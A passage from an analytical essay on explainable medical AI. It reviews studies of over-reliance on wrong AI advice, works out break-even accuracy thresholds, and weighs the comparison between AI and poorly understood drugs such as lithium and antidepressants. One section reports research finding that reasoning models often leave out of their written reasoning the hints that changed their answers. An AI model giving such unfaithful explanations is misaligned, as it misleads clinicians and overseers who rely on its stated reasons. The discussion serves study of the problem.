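These results can support both views that do without explanation. London can point out that no other single feature mattered as much as performance. A defender of institutions can reply that a clinician and all three approvals together add 48.4 points, if their effects can be summed. The researchers also stated the performance as a fact, so respondents had no reason to doubt it. The Spanish health professionals in Ríos-Díaz's study gave stated accuracy little weight, so the same information may affect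 experts and the public differently.

In 2026, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a study of 340 American patients who compared labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. High performance, regulatory approval, checks by a health care provider and evidence of added value over usual care each made patients between 14.1% and 19.3% more likely to trust the app. The study tested eight kinds of information, which did not include how the app reached its conclusions. Zhu and colleagues chose the eight from earlier research in which patients described what influenced their trust, so how AI reaches its conclusions may not have been a priority for those patients. This is weak evidence, because people who have never received an explanation may not think to ask for one.

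## Do explanations help people trust AI only when it is right?

A heat map might lead the radiologist to trust the mammogram model more and stop overruling it. This would harm her patients if the model had usually been wrong when she overruled it.

To see whether explanations increase trust in right advice, wrong advice or both, researchers give people cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong. Some participants see the AI's advice with an explanation and others see it without one. The researchers then compare the groups' decisions separately for right and wrong advice. If an explanation makes people follow both kinds more often, it has made the AI more persuasive without helping people judge when to trust it. Researchers call the habit of following wrong advice over-reliance. Overall accuracy can rise even when over-reliance gets worse, because the AI is usually right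 and the extra correct decisions outnumber the extra mistakes.

### Laypeople and doctors judging skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without advice from an AI system that was right on ten of them. Some people saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

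*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that AI advice with written explanations raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 points when the AI was wrong. Both figures are relative to having no AI. The full results include the effect of the AI's prediction without an explanation.

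| Advice | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. More than two-thirds of the 21-point loss therefore came from the wrong prediction itself rather than the explanation.

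The imbalance between gains and losses is partly arithmetic. People judging without AI were right about 70% of the time. If that was true both for photographs the AI got right and for those it got wrong, their accuracy could rise by at most 30 percentage points on the first kind but fall by up to 70 on the second.

The written explanations seldom contained anything made up. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, so someone who checked the photograph might well have been reassured that the AI was right. When the AI was right, written explanations helped people even if dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, which suggests that the people using them were not judging the quality of the reasons.

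Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Columbia DBMI reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. This is limited evidence that they resisted its errors, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

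Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy improved by about eight points less with a written explanation, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Timing may matter more. When physicians saw the AI's advice and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points.

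### How often the AI has to be right

Whether an explanation improves accuracy on balance depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the AI's accuracy, G the gain when it is right and L the loss when it is wrong, the explanation helps when

pG − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (G + L)

For laypeople who received written explanations, compared with no AI, the break-even point is 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or 61%. The AI was right 83% of the time, so the net benefit was 7.7 points. For the explanation alone, the break-even point is 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or 58%, and the net benefit was about 2.9 points. But Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the formats, so the true benefit may be zero.

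A Chinese experiment found a lower threshold. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students 15 cases each and asked them to choose among five medicines by dividing 100 percentage points between them. The students then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and divided the points again. About half also saw the model's reasoning. The model was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank.

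Accuracy in this experiment means the share of points that students gave to the correct medicine. When the AI was right, explanations raised it from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. The break-even point is therefore 44%, and the net effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points

An earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, which Chapman University hosts, gives different figures in its abstract, a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6. These would put the break-even point at 52% and the net effect at +1.9, but the draft reports a net effect of +3.2. That total comes from another pair of estimates, 6.0 and 4.4, in the draft's results section and appendix. The current version no longer uses the abstract's figures, which also differ from the draft's own table of averages.

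Both AI systems were well above break-even, but that isn't enough reason for a hospital to always show explanations, because the formula treats all errors as equally serious. Missed melanomas can kill people, and AI advice did little to reduce them in the study by Xu and colleagues. It improved laypeople's accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles but only about one point on melanomas, so most of the benefit was fewer false alarms.

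A system can also be above break-even on average but below it for some cases. Xu and colleagues found that their AI tended to do worse than people when a disease looked atypical or when something unexpected appeared in the photograph. Explanations would do the most harm in those cases. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the developer's tests may also not know how accurate its system is.

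The threshold also varies between users. In the Chinese experiment, students who were more accurate than most of their classmates but less confident gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Their break-even point, about 78%, is higher than the AI's accuracy, so the explanations should have made them slightly worse overall. (The draft lists a net gain of 1.0 for them, but its figures imply a loss of 0.7.) The estimates for this group are imprecise, but if they are roughly right, explanations were least helpful to the people whose doubts were most justified.

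### How much of the over-reliance comes from the explanation

Khanna and colleagues propose that explanations persuade because readers take a fluent, detailed explanation as a sign that the answer is right. This is often sensible with people, since a colleague who is guessing tends to hesitate. But a language model can write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong answer, so its fluency is not evidence that the answer is right.

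They test the theory by working out how accurate each student must have thought the AI was. Suppose that a student gives a medicine 30 points and the AI then recommends it. If she knows that the AI is right 73% of the time and that its errors are spread evenly over the other four options, Bayes' rule tells her to raise the figure to

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 / 4) = 82%

If she raises it to 90% instead, she is treating the AI as though it were right 84% of the time.

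By this measure, students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. For students who saw no explanation, the figures were 84% and 76%. Khanna and colleagues emphasise how far the 88% exceeds the AI's true accuracy of 73%, but students overrated the AI even without explanations, which added only three or four points.

The same is true of students who began with the correct answer and then received wrong advice. They had given the correct medicine about 80 points on average. They gave it 36 after a bare recommendation and 21 after one with an explanation. The recommendation alone lowered the score by about 44 points and the explanation lowered it by another 15, so withholding explanations would remove only a small part of the problem.

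Showing the AI's uncertainty had mixed effects. Some students saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, while others saw a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among the others. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a confident explanation cancels the caution that probabilities encourage. However, the difference between these drops is not much larger than its margin of error, and even with explanations, students who saw probabilities scored higher when the AI was wrong (11.6% against 7.3%).

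### Trials with doctors and medical students

Critics of explanations often cite a 2023 trial in *JAMA*. As *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) summarises it, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and a biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The trial also tested the biased AI without explanations, which lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. So the explanations, which were heat maps, did not lower accuracy further. Their defenders had hoped they would alert clinicians to the bias, but they did not.

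Later studies have examined the quality of the explanation separately from the quality of the answer. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI advice, some of it with explanations. The explanations helped when they were sound for right answers and faulty for wrong ones. They did harm when a right answer came with a faulty explanation, which could put people off it, or when a wrong answer came with a correct description of the X-ray, which could lead people to accept it.

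That result makes it hard to improve explanations simply by making them more accurate. A developer who removed every false statement from the explanations of wrong answers would also remove the clues that the answers were wrong.

Explanations may harm beginners more than they help them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The break-even formula gives no useful threshold for this trial, because there was no clear gain to weigh against the loss.

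Results for specialists are better, though modest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when the system added a heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists scored significantly higher with an AI that gave explanations than with an ordinary AI. The difference was 2.8 points on balanced accuracy, a measure that gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight.

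### Explanations that people can check

Defenders of explanation can accept most of these findings and reply that the explanations were the wrong kind. An explanation protects people from errors only if it gives them something to check and the check fails more often for wrong answers than for right ones.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could help. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor who reads its explanations finds a serious flaw in 10% of those for right answers and 50% of those for wrong ones. She will find flaws in 18 explanations, and 10 of those 18 answers will be wrong. Only 10 of the other 82 answers will be wrong, so she knows which cases to examine again. If she found flaws in 10% of explanations whether the answer was right or wrong, 20% of the answers she doubted would be wrong, the same as for the AI's answers overall, and reading the explanations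 would not have helped her find the errors.

On this account, expertise matters because an expert finds more of the flaws in an explanation. A layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border cannot tell whether that border is unusual for a harmless mole, but a dermatologist can.

The best recent test of this idea, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief argument for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate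 than those who saw the short answer.

Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not help radiologists reject bad advice in a study by Spitzer and colleagues. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the short answer 30.6% of the time. The researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors is therefore broader than their figures support. Radiologists did accept right diagnoses somewhat more often when they saw the reasoning, but GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate in that format, with 16 of the 20 cases right compared with 15 for the short answer. The advantage of seeing the reasoning was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, although it was still significant in a regression that adjusted for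 GPT-4's correctness.

This result is still better than the one for laypeople, because the radiologists followed good advice more often without following bad advice more often. However, the figures for bad advice come from only four or five cases per format.

The ranked list did worse than either, so detail alone does not make an explanation easier to check. Radiologists accepted the list's top suggestion 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that seeing five named options made radiologists less likely to think of others.

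Explanations may also help doctors recognize when they are unsure of a diagnosis and could order another test. In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians working without AI were poor judges of their own diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.08 between their confidence and their accuracy. With written explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49, even though the explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did.

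The defence applies to approximate explanations too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds to critics who fault explanations such as those from LIME and SHAP for only approximating a black box's reasoning. It argues that an approximation can still improve users' working understanding of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The dermatologists' 2.8-point gain is evidence that joint accuracy can improve, though the neurosurgeons' results suggest that it may not. The test of an explanation is whether it helps people make better decisions, which it can do without exactly reproducing what the system did.

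### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

In the skin study, one model classified the photograph and another, GPT-4V, then wrote an explanation to justify the classification. The explanation could not have been a report of how the first model reached its answer, although a language model's explanation reads like one.

Even when a model explains its own answer, the explanation may be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers could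 not take length as a sign that nothing was left out. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and the percentages may not apply to them. But in 2026 Spitzer and colleagues still listed unfaithful explanations among the obstacles to using a model's stated reasoning to verify how it works.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A radiologist who wants to check a diagnosis can look for the mass that the explanation describes. If the mass is there and supports the diagnosis, she has a good reason to accept the diagnosis, however the model reached it.

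Someone who wants to check the model itself needs to know what its predictions actually depend on. Suppose a melanoma classifier had learned to respond to the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. A language model asked to explain its classifications would probably write about borders and colours, and dermatologists would find the explanations sensible, but the classifier would fail on unmarked moles. Caruana and colleagues could find the asthma rule because they were reading the model's own terms, whereas a plausible account from a language model would have been more likely to hide it.

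## What patients rely on when they take a medicine nobody fully understands

Sceptics usually assume that patients trust medicines without an explanation of how they work. But "nobody understands this drug" can mean that scientists do not know its mechanism of action, that scientists know it but the prescribing doctor does not, or that the doctor knows it but the patient does not. The comparison with black-box AI works best in the first case. If scientists do know the mechanism, a patient who trusts the drug may simply be relying on their understanding.

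### Aspirin, lithium and paracetamol

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and it became one of the most widely used drugs in the world before anyone knew why it worked. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. Aspirin is therefore no longer a good example of a medicine that people take without anyone knowing how it works. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, still mention it as a medicine that professionals may prescribe without fully understanding why it works. That may be true of some doctors, but scientists have had a good account of aspirin for more than 50 years.

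Lithium is a better example. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls its discovery a "comedy of errors". The Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried it on about a dozen patients because of a theory about uric acid and mania that turned out to be completely false. Lithium had seemed to calm his laboratory animals, but he had injected it into their abdomens, which causes painful ulcers, and they may have kept still because of the pain. Cade later banned the drug in his own hospital. Elsewhere, cardiologists recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a salt substitute, and many died of lithium poisoning.

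Psychiatrists came to accept lithium after the Danish researcher Mogens Schou found, first in dogs, that it was safe as long as its level in the blood stayed within a certain range. He established the range by experiment, without knowing how the drug worked. His controlled trial followed in 1970, but critics of his methods still delayed the drug's use in Britain and the United States.

Researchers have since proposed many mechanisms. The most influential theory concerns inositol, which cells use to pass on signals. Lithium blocks an enzyme that helps to replenish inositol. Overactive brain cells should run short of it first, which would explain how lithium could calm them and leave others alone. If the theory is right, another drug that blocks the same enzyme should act like lithium. Ebselen blocks it and also lowers inositol in the brain, but Belmaker's laboratory reported in 2020 that it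 did not reproduce lithium's effects in important behavioural tests. A rival theory concerns the enzyme GSK-3. Lithium blocks this enzyme only at or above the top of the dose range that doctors use, so the effect may have more to do with lithium's toxicity than with its benefits.

Belmaker also points out that each generation of researchers found that lithium affected whatever part of brain chemistry was then in fashion. He concludes that the mechanism is still unknown after seven decades of research. Some specialists are more confident. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder*, a review from July 2026, attributes the benefits to several actions inside cells, including the effects on both enzymes. But *Lithium Therapeutic Functions*, from February 2026, states that the mechanism "still needs to be fully elucidated".

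They disagree mainly about how much proof an explanation needs. It is well established that lithium blocks these enzymes, but nobody has shown that this is why patients improve. Silcox, Rai and Sharma, in *Trust, but Verify*, count only a "proven" explanation as a mechanism of action, and lithium does not have one. As a result, according to Belmaker, doctors have no laboratory test to predict which patients will respond to lithium, and chemists have no rational way to design a better version.

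Scientists understand paracetamol less well than aspirin but better than lithium. Doctors first used it in the 1890s, and it has been on general sale since the 1950s. Pharmacologists long suspected that it worked like aspirin, but it does little to reduce inflammation. They have since found that the brain converts part of each dose into a compound that acts on pain pathways, though they have not settled how much of the relief comes from this. Babic and colleagues use paracetamol as their example of trust without understanding. They are right that the account is incomplete, but scientists know a good deal about the drug.

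### What American law requires

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company does not have to show how the drug works. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* lists the regulator's main concerns as whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the labelling is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing methods can ensure the drug's quality. However, *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that developers who understand a drug's mechanism well may be able to shorten or skip the middle phase of testing. It also gives the diabetes drug metformin as an example of a widely used medicine whose action remains unclear.

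Patients who rely on a drug's approval have good reason to believe that it does something, but not that it is the best available. Belmaker explains that a company with a close copy of an existing psychiatric drug must show in at least two large trials that the copy works better than a placebo, but does not have to show that it works better than the existing drug.

The law requires companies to disclose when they don't know how a drug works. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1997), if a drug's mode of action was unknown, the label had to contain "a statement about the lack of information". The current rules, published online as the eCFR, require a numbered subsection on the mechanism of action in the full prescribing information. According to FDAnews' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Pharmacology Product Labeling*, companies should describe there how the drug acts on cells, tissues,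 organs and the whole body. A psychiatrist who looks up lithium will read there that its mechanism as a mood stabiliser is unknown. Such labels are transparent about the missing explanation, but they are written mainly for doctors.

### How many drugs have no known mechanism?

Estimates of the share of approved drugs whose workings are not fully understood range from about 1% to about 31%, largely because researchers count different things. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, cited earlier reviews in which 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on) and up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. They then checked a database of 1,382 approved drugs, which listed 127 without a known target. They set aside 49, including creams and diagnostic agents. For the other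 78, they used software to compare each drug's chemical structure with those of compounds known to act on particular targets, and then searched the literature. Other scientists had often already published the target, but the database didn't include it. Only 13 drugs were left without a plausible target.

Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues also found that an accepted explanation of how a drug works could be wrong. Specialists believed that benzquinamide, a drug for nausea, worked through certain histamine and muscarinic receptors, and the database listed these as its targets. The researchers found no direct evidence for this in the literature, and in their own tests the drug had no substantial effect on those receptors but acted on others.

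*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) sorts new drugs from 2013 to 2023 by mechanism and marks some mechanisms as unclear. *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs* (Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez, 2013) uses the labels of drugs approved from 1980 to 2012 to record whether each mechanism was known, unknown or only hypothesised.

| Study | Drugs | What counted as unexplained | Share |
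|---|---|---|---|
| Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues | 1,382 in a drug database | No plausible target | 1% |
| Lau and Seifert | 424 European approvals | Mechanism unclear | 3% |
| Lau and Seifert | 583 American approvals | Mechanism unclear | 8% |
| Araujo and colleagues | 902 American approvals | Mechanism unknown or hypothesised on the label | 31% |

The lowest figure is too low for this purpose, because scientists can know a drug's target without knowing how acting on it helps the patient. Lau and Seifert's figures may also be too low, since their categories include "antibody" and "vaccine", which describe what a product is more than how it works. The label study's figure is probably too high. The study counted no anti-inflammatory or antirheumatic drug as having a known mechanism, although this class includes relatives of ibuprofen, which block the same enzyme as aspirin. Companies seem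 to word these labels cautiously. The most useful estimate for recent American drugs is probably 8%, and the share is likely to be higher among older ones.

The share of drugs with a known mechanism varies widely between fields. Araujo and colleagues found a known mechanism for 92.9% of drugs against infections but only 19.8% of drugs for the nervous system. The figure was 3.8% for the group that includes antidepressants. Patients who take antibiotics are therefore usually taking drugs that scientists understand, unlike most patients who take psychiatric drugs. The sceptics' premise is sound for psychiatry and much of neurology, but exaggerated for medicine as a whole.

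### What patients know about their own medicines

Many patients don't know basic facts about their medicines, let alone how they work. In a 2005 study in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings*, Amgad Makaryus and Eli Friedman questioned 43 patients who were leaving a New York hospital. Only 12 could list all their medicines, and 16 could say what all of them were for. The study was small, and recent illness may have made the patients less attentive, but it is hard to believe that many of them trusted their medicines because they understood how the drugs worked.

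Patients are unlikely to be relying on trial results either. *Public thresholds for antidepressant effectiveness and adverse drug reaction rates*, a survey from July 2026, asked 205 people how much various treatments would help someone with moderate depression, who scored 34 on a scale where higher numbers mean worse symptoms. On average, they expected medication to lower the score by 9.9 points. The researchers put the true benefit at 2.99 points and concluded that the public overestimates these drugs.

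That comparison may not be quite fair. Antidepressants usually beat a placebo by roughly three points, whereas the participants were estimating a patient's total improvement. But they also expected an untreated patient to get worse by 8.8 points, so they credited the drug with a difference of nearly 19 points. Their answers also ranged from complete recovery to the worst possible score. If public trust in antidepressants came from trial results, people's estimates should have been closer to those results and to one another.

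This is a problem for the view that patients trust drugs because of tests, but not for London's argument, which is about what trust should rest on. Doctors may know about the trials on their patients' behalf, but the survey Price cited on physicians' knowledge of drug approvals suggests that this knowledge is patchy too.

Some patients judge a medicine by how they feel on it. *Recovery from recurrent depression with mindfulness-based cognitive therapy and antidepressants* reports interviews with people who had taken antidepressants for repeated depression. One called them "happy pills" and had never thought much about what they did, but reported feeling less bad while taking them. Feeling better is weak evidence that a drug works, because depression often lifts without treatment and a placebo can also make people feel better. It is at least evidence about that particular patient, which a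 trial cannot supply. Patients cannot judge many other treatments this way, because a person who takes a drug to prevent a stroke, for example, feels nothing when it works.

### The chemical imbalance story

Other patients in those interviews did have an explanation. When they joined the study, many believed that their depression came from a chemical disruption in the brain, often a shortage of serotonin, which carries signals between nerve cells. A woman called Annie started taking antidepressants because her doctor told her she had less serotonin than other people. Some patients compared their pills to insulin for diabetes.

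This is the strongest evidence against the sceptics' premise, because antidepressants are among the drugs whose workings scientists understand least. The experiments with doctors and algorithms described earlier did not show whether patients believe they understand their medicines, but many people who trusted antidepressants apparently believed they understood them.

The explanation they had received was poor. Most modern antidepressants first slow the removal of serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, but scientists do not know how this relieves depression. Nor does the drugs' effect on serotonin show that depressed people were short of it, just as aspirin's effect on headaches does not show that a shortage of aspirin causes them. Schroder, Tovey and colleagues (2025), in *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?*, note that studies in the 1960s and 1970s failed to support the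 simple version of the serotonin theory. In 2022 the psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff and others reviewed the evidence and found no reliable link between serotonin and depression.

The phrase became popular anyway. Schroder and colleagues searched millions of digitised books and found that its use rose steeply only after the new antidepressants appeared in the 1980s, when companies promoted them with advertisements that blamed depression on a chemical imbalance. Moncrieff, a prominent critic of these drugs, also holds marketing responsible in *Against the stream* (2018). Some leading psychiatrists replied to the 2022 review that their profession had never seriously held the theory. But in one survey that Schroder and colleagues cite, 90% of social workers said they used the explanation with patients.

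In an experiment published in 2014, the American psychologists Joshua Kemp, James Lickel and Brett Deacon tested whether the chemical imbalance story made people trust the drugs. They gave a sham biological test to students who had been depressed, then told some that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression and others that it had not. Those told they had an imbalance considered drugs more credible and more effective than psychotherapy. They were also more pessimistic about recovering, and they blamed themselves no less. Because the experiment compared drugs with psychotherapy, part of the effect may have been reduced trust in psychotherapy rather than greater trust in drugs. One of the patients in the interviews similarly could not see how mindfulness would help with depression "generated by a chemical imbalance".

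The evidence from people taking the drugs is weaker. Schroder and colleagues cite a survey of 1,829 New Zealanders who had been prescribed antidepressants, in which those who believed more strongly in the chemical imbalance explanation of depression also rated their medication as more effective. The belief may have raised their opinion of the drug, but recovering on a pill said to correct an imbalance could also have strengthened the belief.

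Schroder and colleagues' own study suggests that the source of the story matters as much as its content. They asked students at three American universities where they had heard of the chemical imbalance and how strongly they believed it was a cause of depression. The students most often mentioned classes (443 students), followed by the internet and other media (342), other people (219) and healthcare providers (200). After the researchers accounted for the other sources and for the students' symptoms, family history and treatment, only those who had heard it from a healthcare provider believed it more strongly. The difference was about half a point on a four-point scale, and slightly smaller but still clear among students with a diagnosis of depression.

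The study cannot prove that providers caused students to believe the explanation, because students who already believed it may have been more likely to remember hearing it from a doctor. Still, if the explanation were persuasive on its own, it should also have persuaded students who heard it in lectures. People probably believed it because they trusted the person who gave it. If so, it is hard to tell how much of a patient's confidence in a drug comes from a doctor's explanation and how much comes from existing trust in the doctor.

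Defenders of explanation should find this episode more worrying than comforting. A simple story about mechanism seems to have made drug treatment more credible, as the psychological claim predicts. But the story was wrong, and it may have put some patients off a treatment that, according to Schroder and colleagues, works about as well as medication for most cases of depression. Some patients also felt deceived when they learned in 2022 how little evidence there was for the story.

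### Trust in doctors and regulators can fall

The comparison with medicines also assumes that people trust medicine, but many people in the United States trust it less than they used to. Roy Perlis and others reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024 that the share of adults with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Trust fell in every social group they examined, and people with less trust were less likely to have been vaccinated against Covid-19 or influenza.

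April 2020 was an unusual starting point because people were applauding hospital staff in the first weeks of the pandemic. Some of the fall may have been a return to normal, and many people who no longer had "a lot" of trust probably still had some. People also distinguish between medicine in general and their own doctor. In a January 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 85% of Americans trusted their own doctor at least a fair amount to make the right health recommendations, down from 93% in June 2023. The share who trusted the FDA that much fell from 65% to 53% over the same period.

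Babic and colleagues argue that the public would not trust an FDA-approved drug if it generally believed that the agency had no interest in patients' safety. These polls do not show that Americans believe this, but they do show that confidence in the agency can change quickly. Scientists understood how drugs work at least as well in 2024 as in 2020, so a loss of understanding cannot explain the decline. That favours the view that trust in medicine depends largely on people and institutions. The decline also means that an AI developer who hopes to benefit from people's trust in medicine would have less of it to draw on than in 2020. A patient who never asked how lithium works may well start asking if he stops trusting his psychiatrist.

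## Is an AI system enough like a drug?

If the sceptics are right, the lithium patient has good reason to trust his tablets although nobody knows how they work. The woman with the mammogram has a similar reason to trust the AI model only if it resembles a drug in the ways that make drug trials informative. Critics have pointed to several differences, most of which concern the conditions in which people use a system rather than how well its workings are understood.

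### What the comparison can establish

*Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2025) uses the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science to analyse the comparison. Some analogies are predictive. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living creatures because they resemble Earth in several ways. Such an argument is only as strong as the link between the shared features and the predicted one.

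London's comparison, read as a prediction, starts from three features that drugs and machine learning share. Researchers establish that a drug is associated with recovery, much as a model learns which inputs are associated with which outputs. Neither finding depends on a theory of the disease, and in both cases the inner workings are obscure. Trials can still show which drugs work, so they should be able to show which AI systems work.

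Ratti and Zuchowski object that the conclusion does not follow from the three features. Medical researchers learned from experience that trials work for drugs despite these features, which makes it likely, but not certain, that something similar will work for AI. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore call the analogy "generative", meaning that it suggests a method to try. After Watson and Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, the physicist George Gamow proposed treating the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem. The comparison was useful because it gave scientists possible codes to test.

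This claim is more modest than the one London's comparison seems to make, and easier to defend. But the three features also leave out why trials work. Random assignment makes the two groups of patients alike on average at the start, so a later difference probably comes from the treatment, whether or not anyone understands how the treatment works. The result is a good guide to future patients if the product stays the same and the patients, settings and users resemble those in the trial. A tablet usually meets these conditions more easily than software does.

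### What drug research finds out besides whether a drug works

Ratti and Zuchowski adopt London and Jonathan Kimmelman's idea that drug research produces information as well as drugs. A substance heals people only under certain conditions. Lithium, for example, must stay within a safe range in the blood. London and Kimmelman call the full set of conditions an "intervention ensemble". It covers the treatment (such as dose and timing), the population (such as diagnosis and age) and the outcome (what researchers measure, and for how long). Researchers adjust these conditions until they find the best balance of benefit and risk, and the limits beyond which the drug is no longer useful.

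For AI, Ratti and Zuchowski propose a "learning ensemble", which also has three parts:

- the conditions in which the system works, including its users, its hardware and the data it needs
- its performance, including which kinds of error the developers chose to reduce at the cost of others
- its function, meaning what people are supposed to do with its output.

They illustrate function with an electric screwdriver. Its effect is to turn screws, but its owner may want to hang a painting. Similarly, a model may sort scans accurately without helping anyone decide whom to treat. Testing a system as one source of advice among several does not show that it can safely make the decision alone.

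A doctor who prescribes a drug can compare her patient with the people it was meant for, but a hospital that buys a mammogram model would need to make a wider comparison, covering its scanners, its patients and how its radiologists use the model's rating.

Machine learning also has faults with no close counterpart in drugs. A model may learn a "shortcut", classifying images by a non-medical feature that happened to accompany the disease in its training data. Ratti and Zuchowski accept that programs that explain a model's output can expose some shortcuts, for instance by showing that the model relied on parts of an image unrelated to the disease. They base trust on reliability, but still think explanations can help check it.

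### Which facts about the patient count?

Chan calls the comparison with lithium "inapt" because a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows which facts she is basing her decision on. She knows that her patient has unstable moods, and she can look up the age and sex of the people in lithium's trials and how often the drug helped them. If a black box recommended a treatment, she might learn how likely it was to work, but she would not know which facts about the patient had led to the recommendation. Even a list of the age groups in the system's data would not show whether the system gave any weight to age.

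Chan considers the reply that a doctor could look up trials of the treatment the system recommends. If those trials cover her patient's illness, she can confirm the advice herself, which is the "co-pilot" use he permits. But if no trial has tested the treatment for that illness, she could not learn from the published trials why the system chose it.

Chan also says that he would not prescribe lithium to someone whose age or ethnicity was very poorly represented in its trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare a patient with a black-box system's training data in the same way. To do this, she needs a published description of the data, not an explanation of the output.

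Their reply works for deciding whether to use a system on this kind of patient at all, but the doctor still does not know what produced a particular result. She lacks part of that knowledge with lithium too, since she knows why she chose the drug but not why it will work for this man.

Chan's contrast also depends on which part of medicine the AI replaces. In his example, the AI chooses the treatment, as a psychiatrist would. A trial of lithium tests the same treatment on many patients, whereas a trial of an AI adviser tests many different choices and averages the results, which could hide consistently bad advice to a small group. His objection is therefore strong against systems that recommend untested treatments, but weaker against a mammogram model, which does the same job for every patient and whose answers doctors can check with further tests.

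### When the clinic changes

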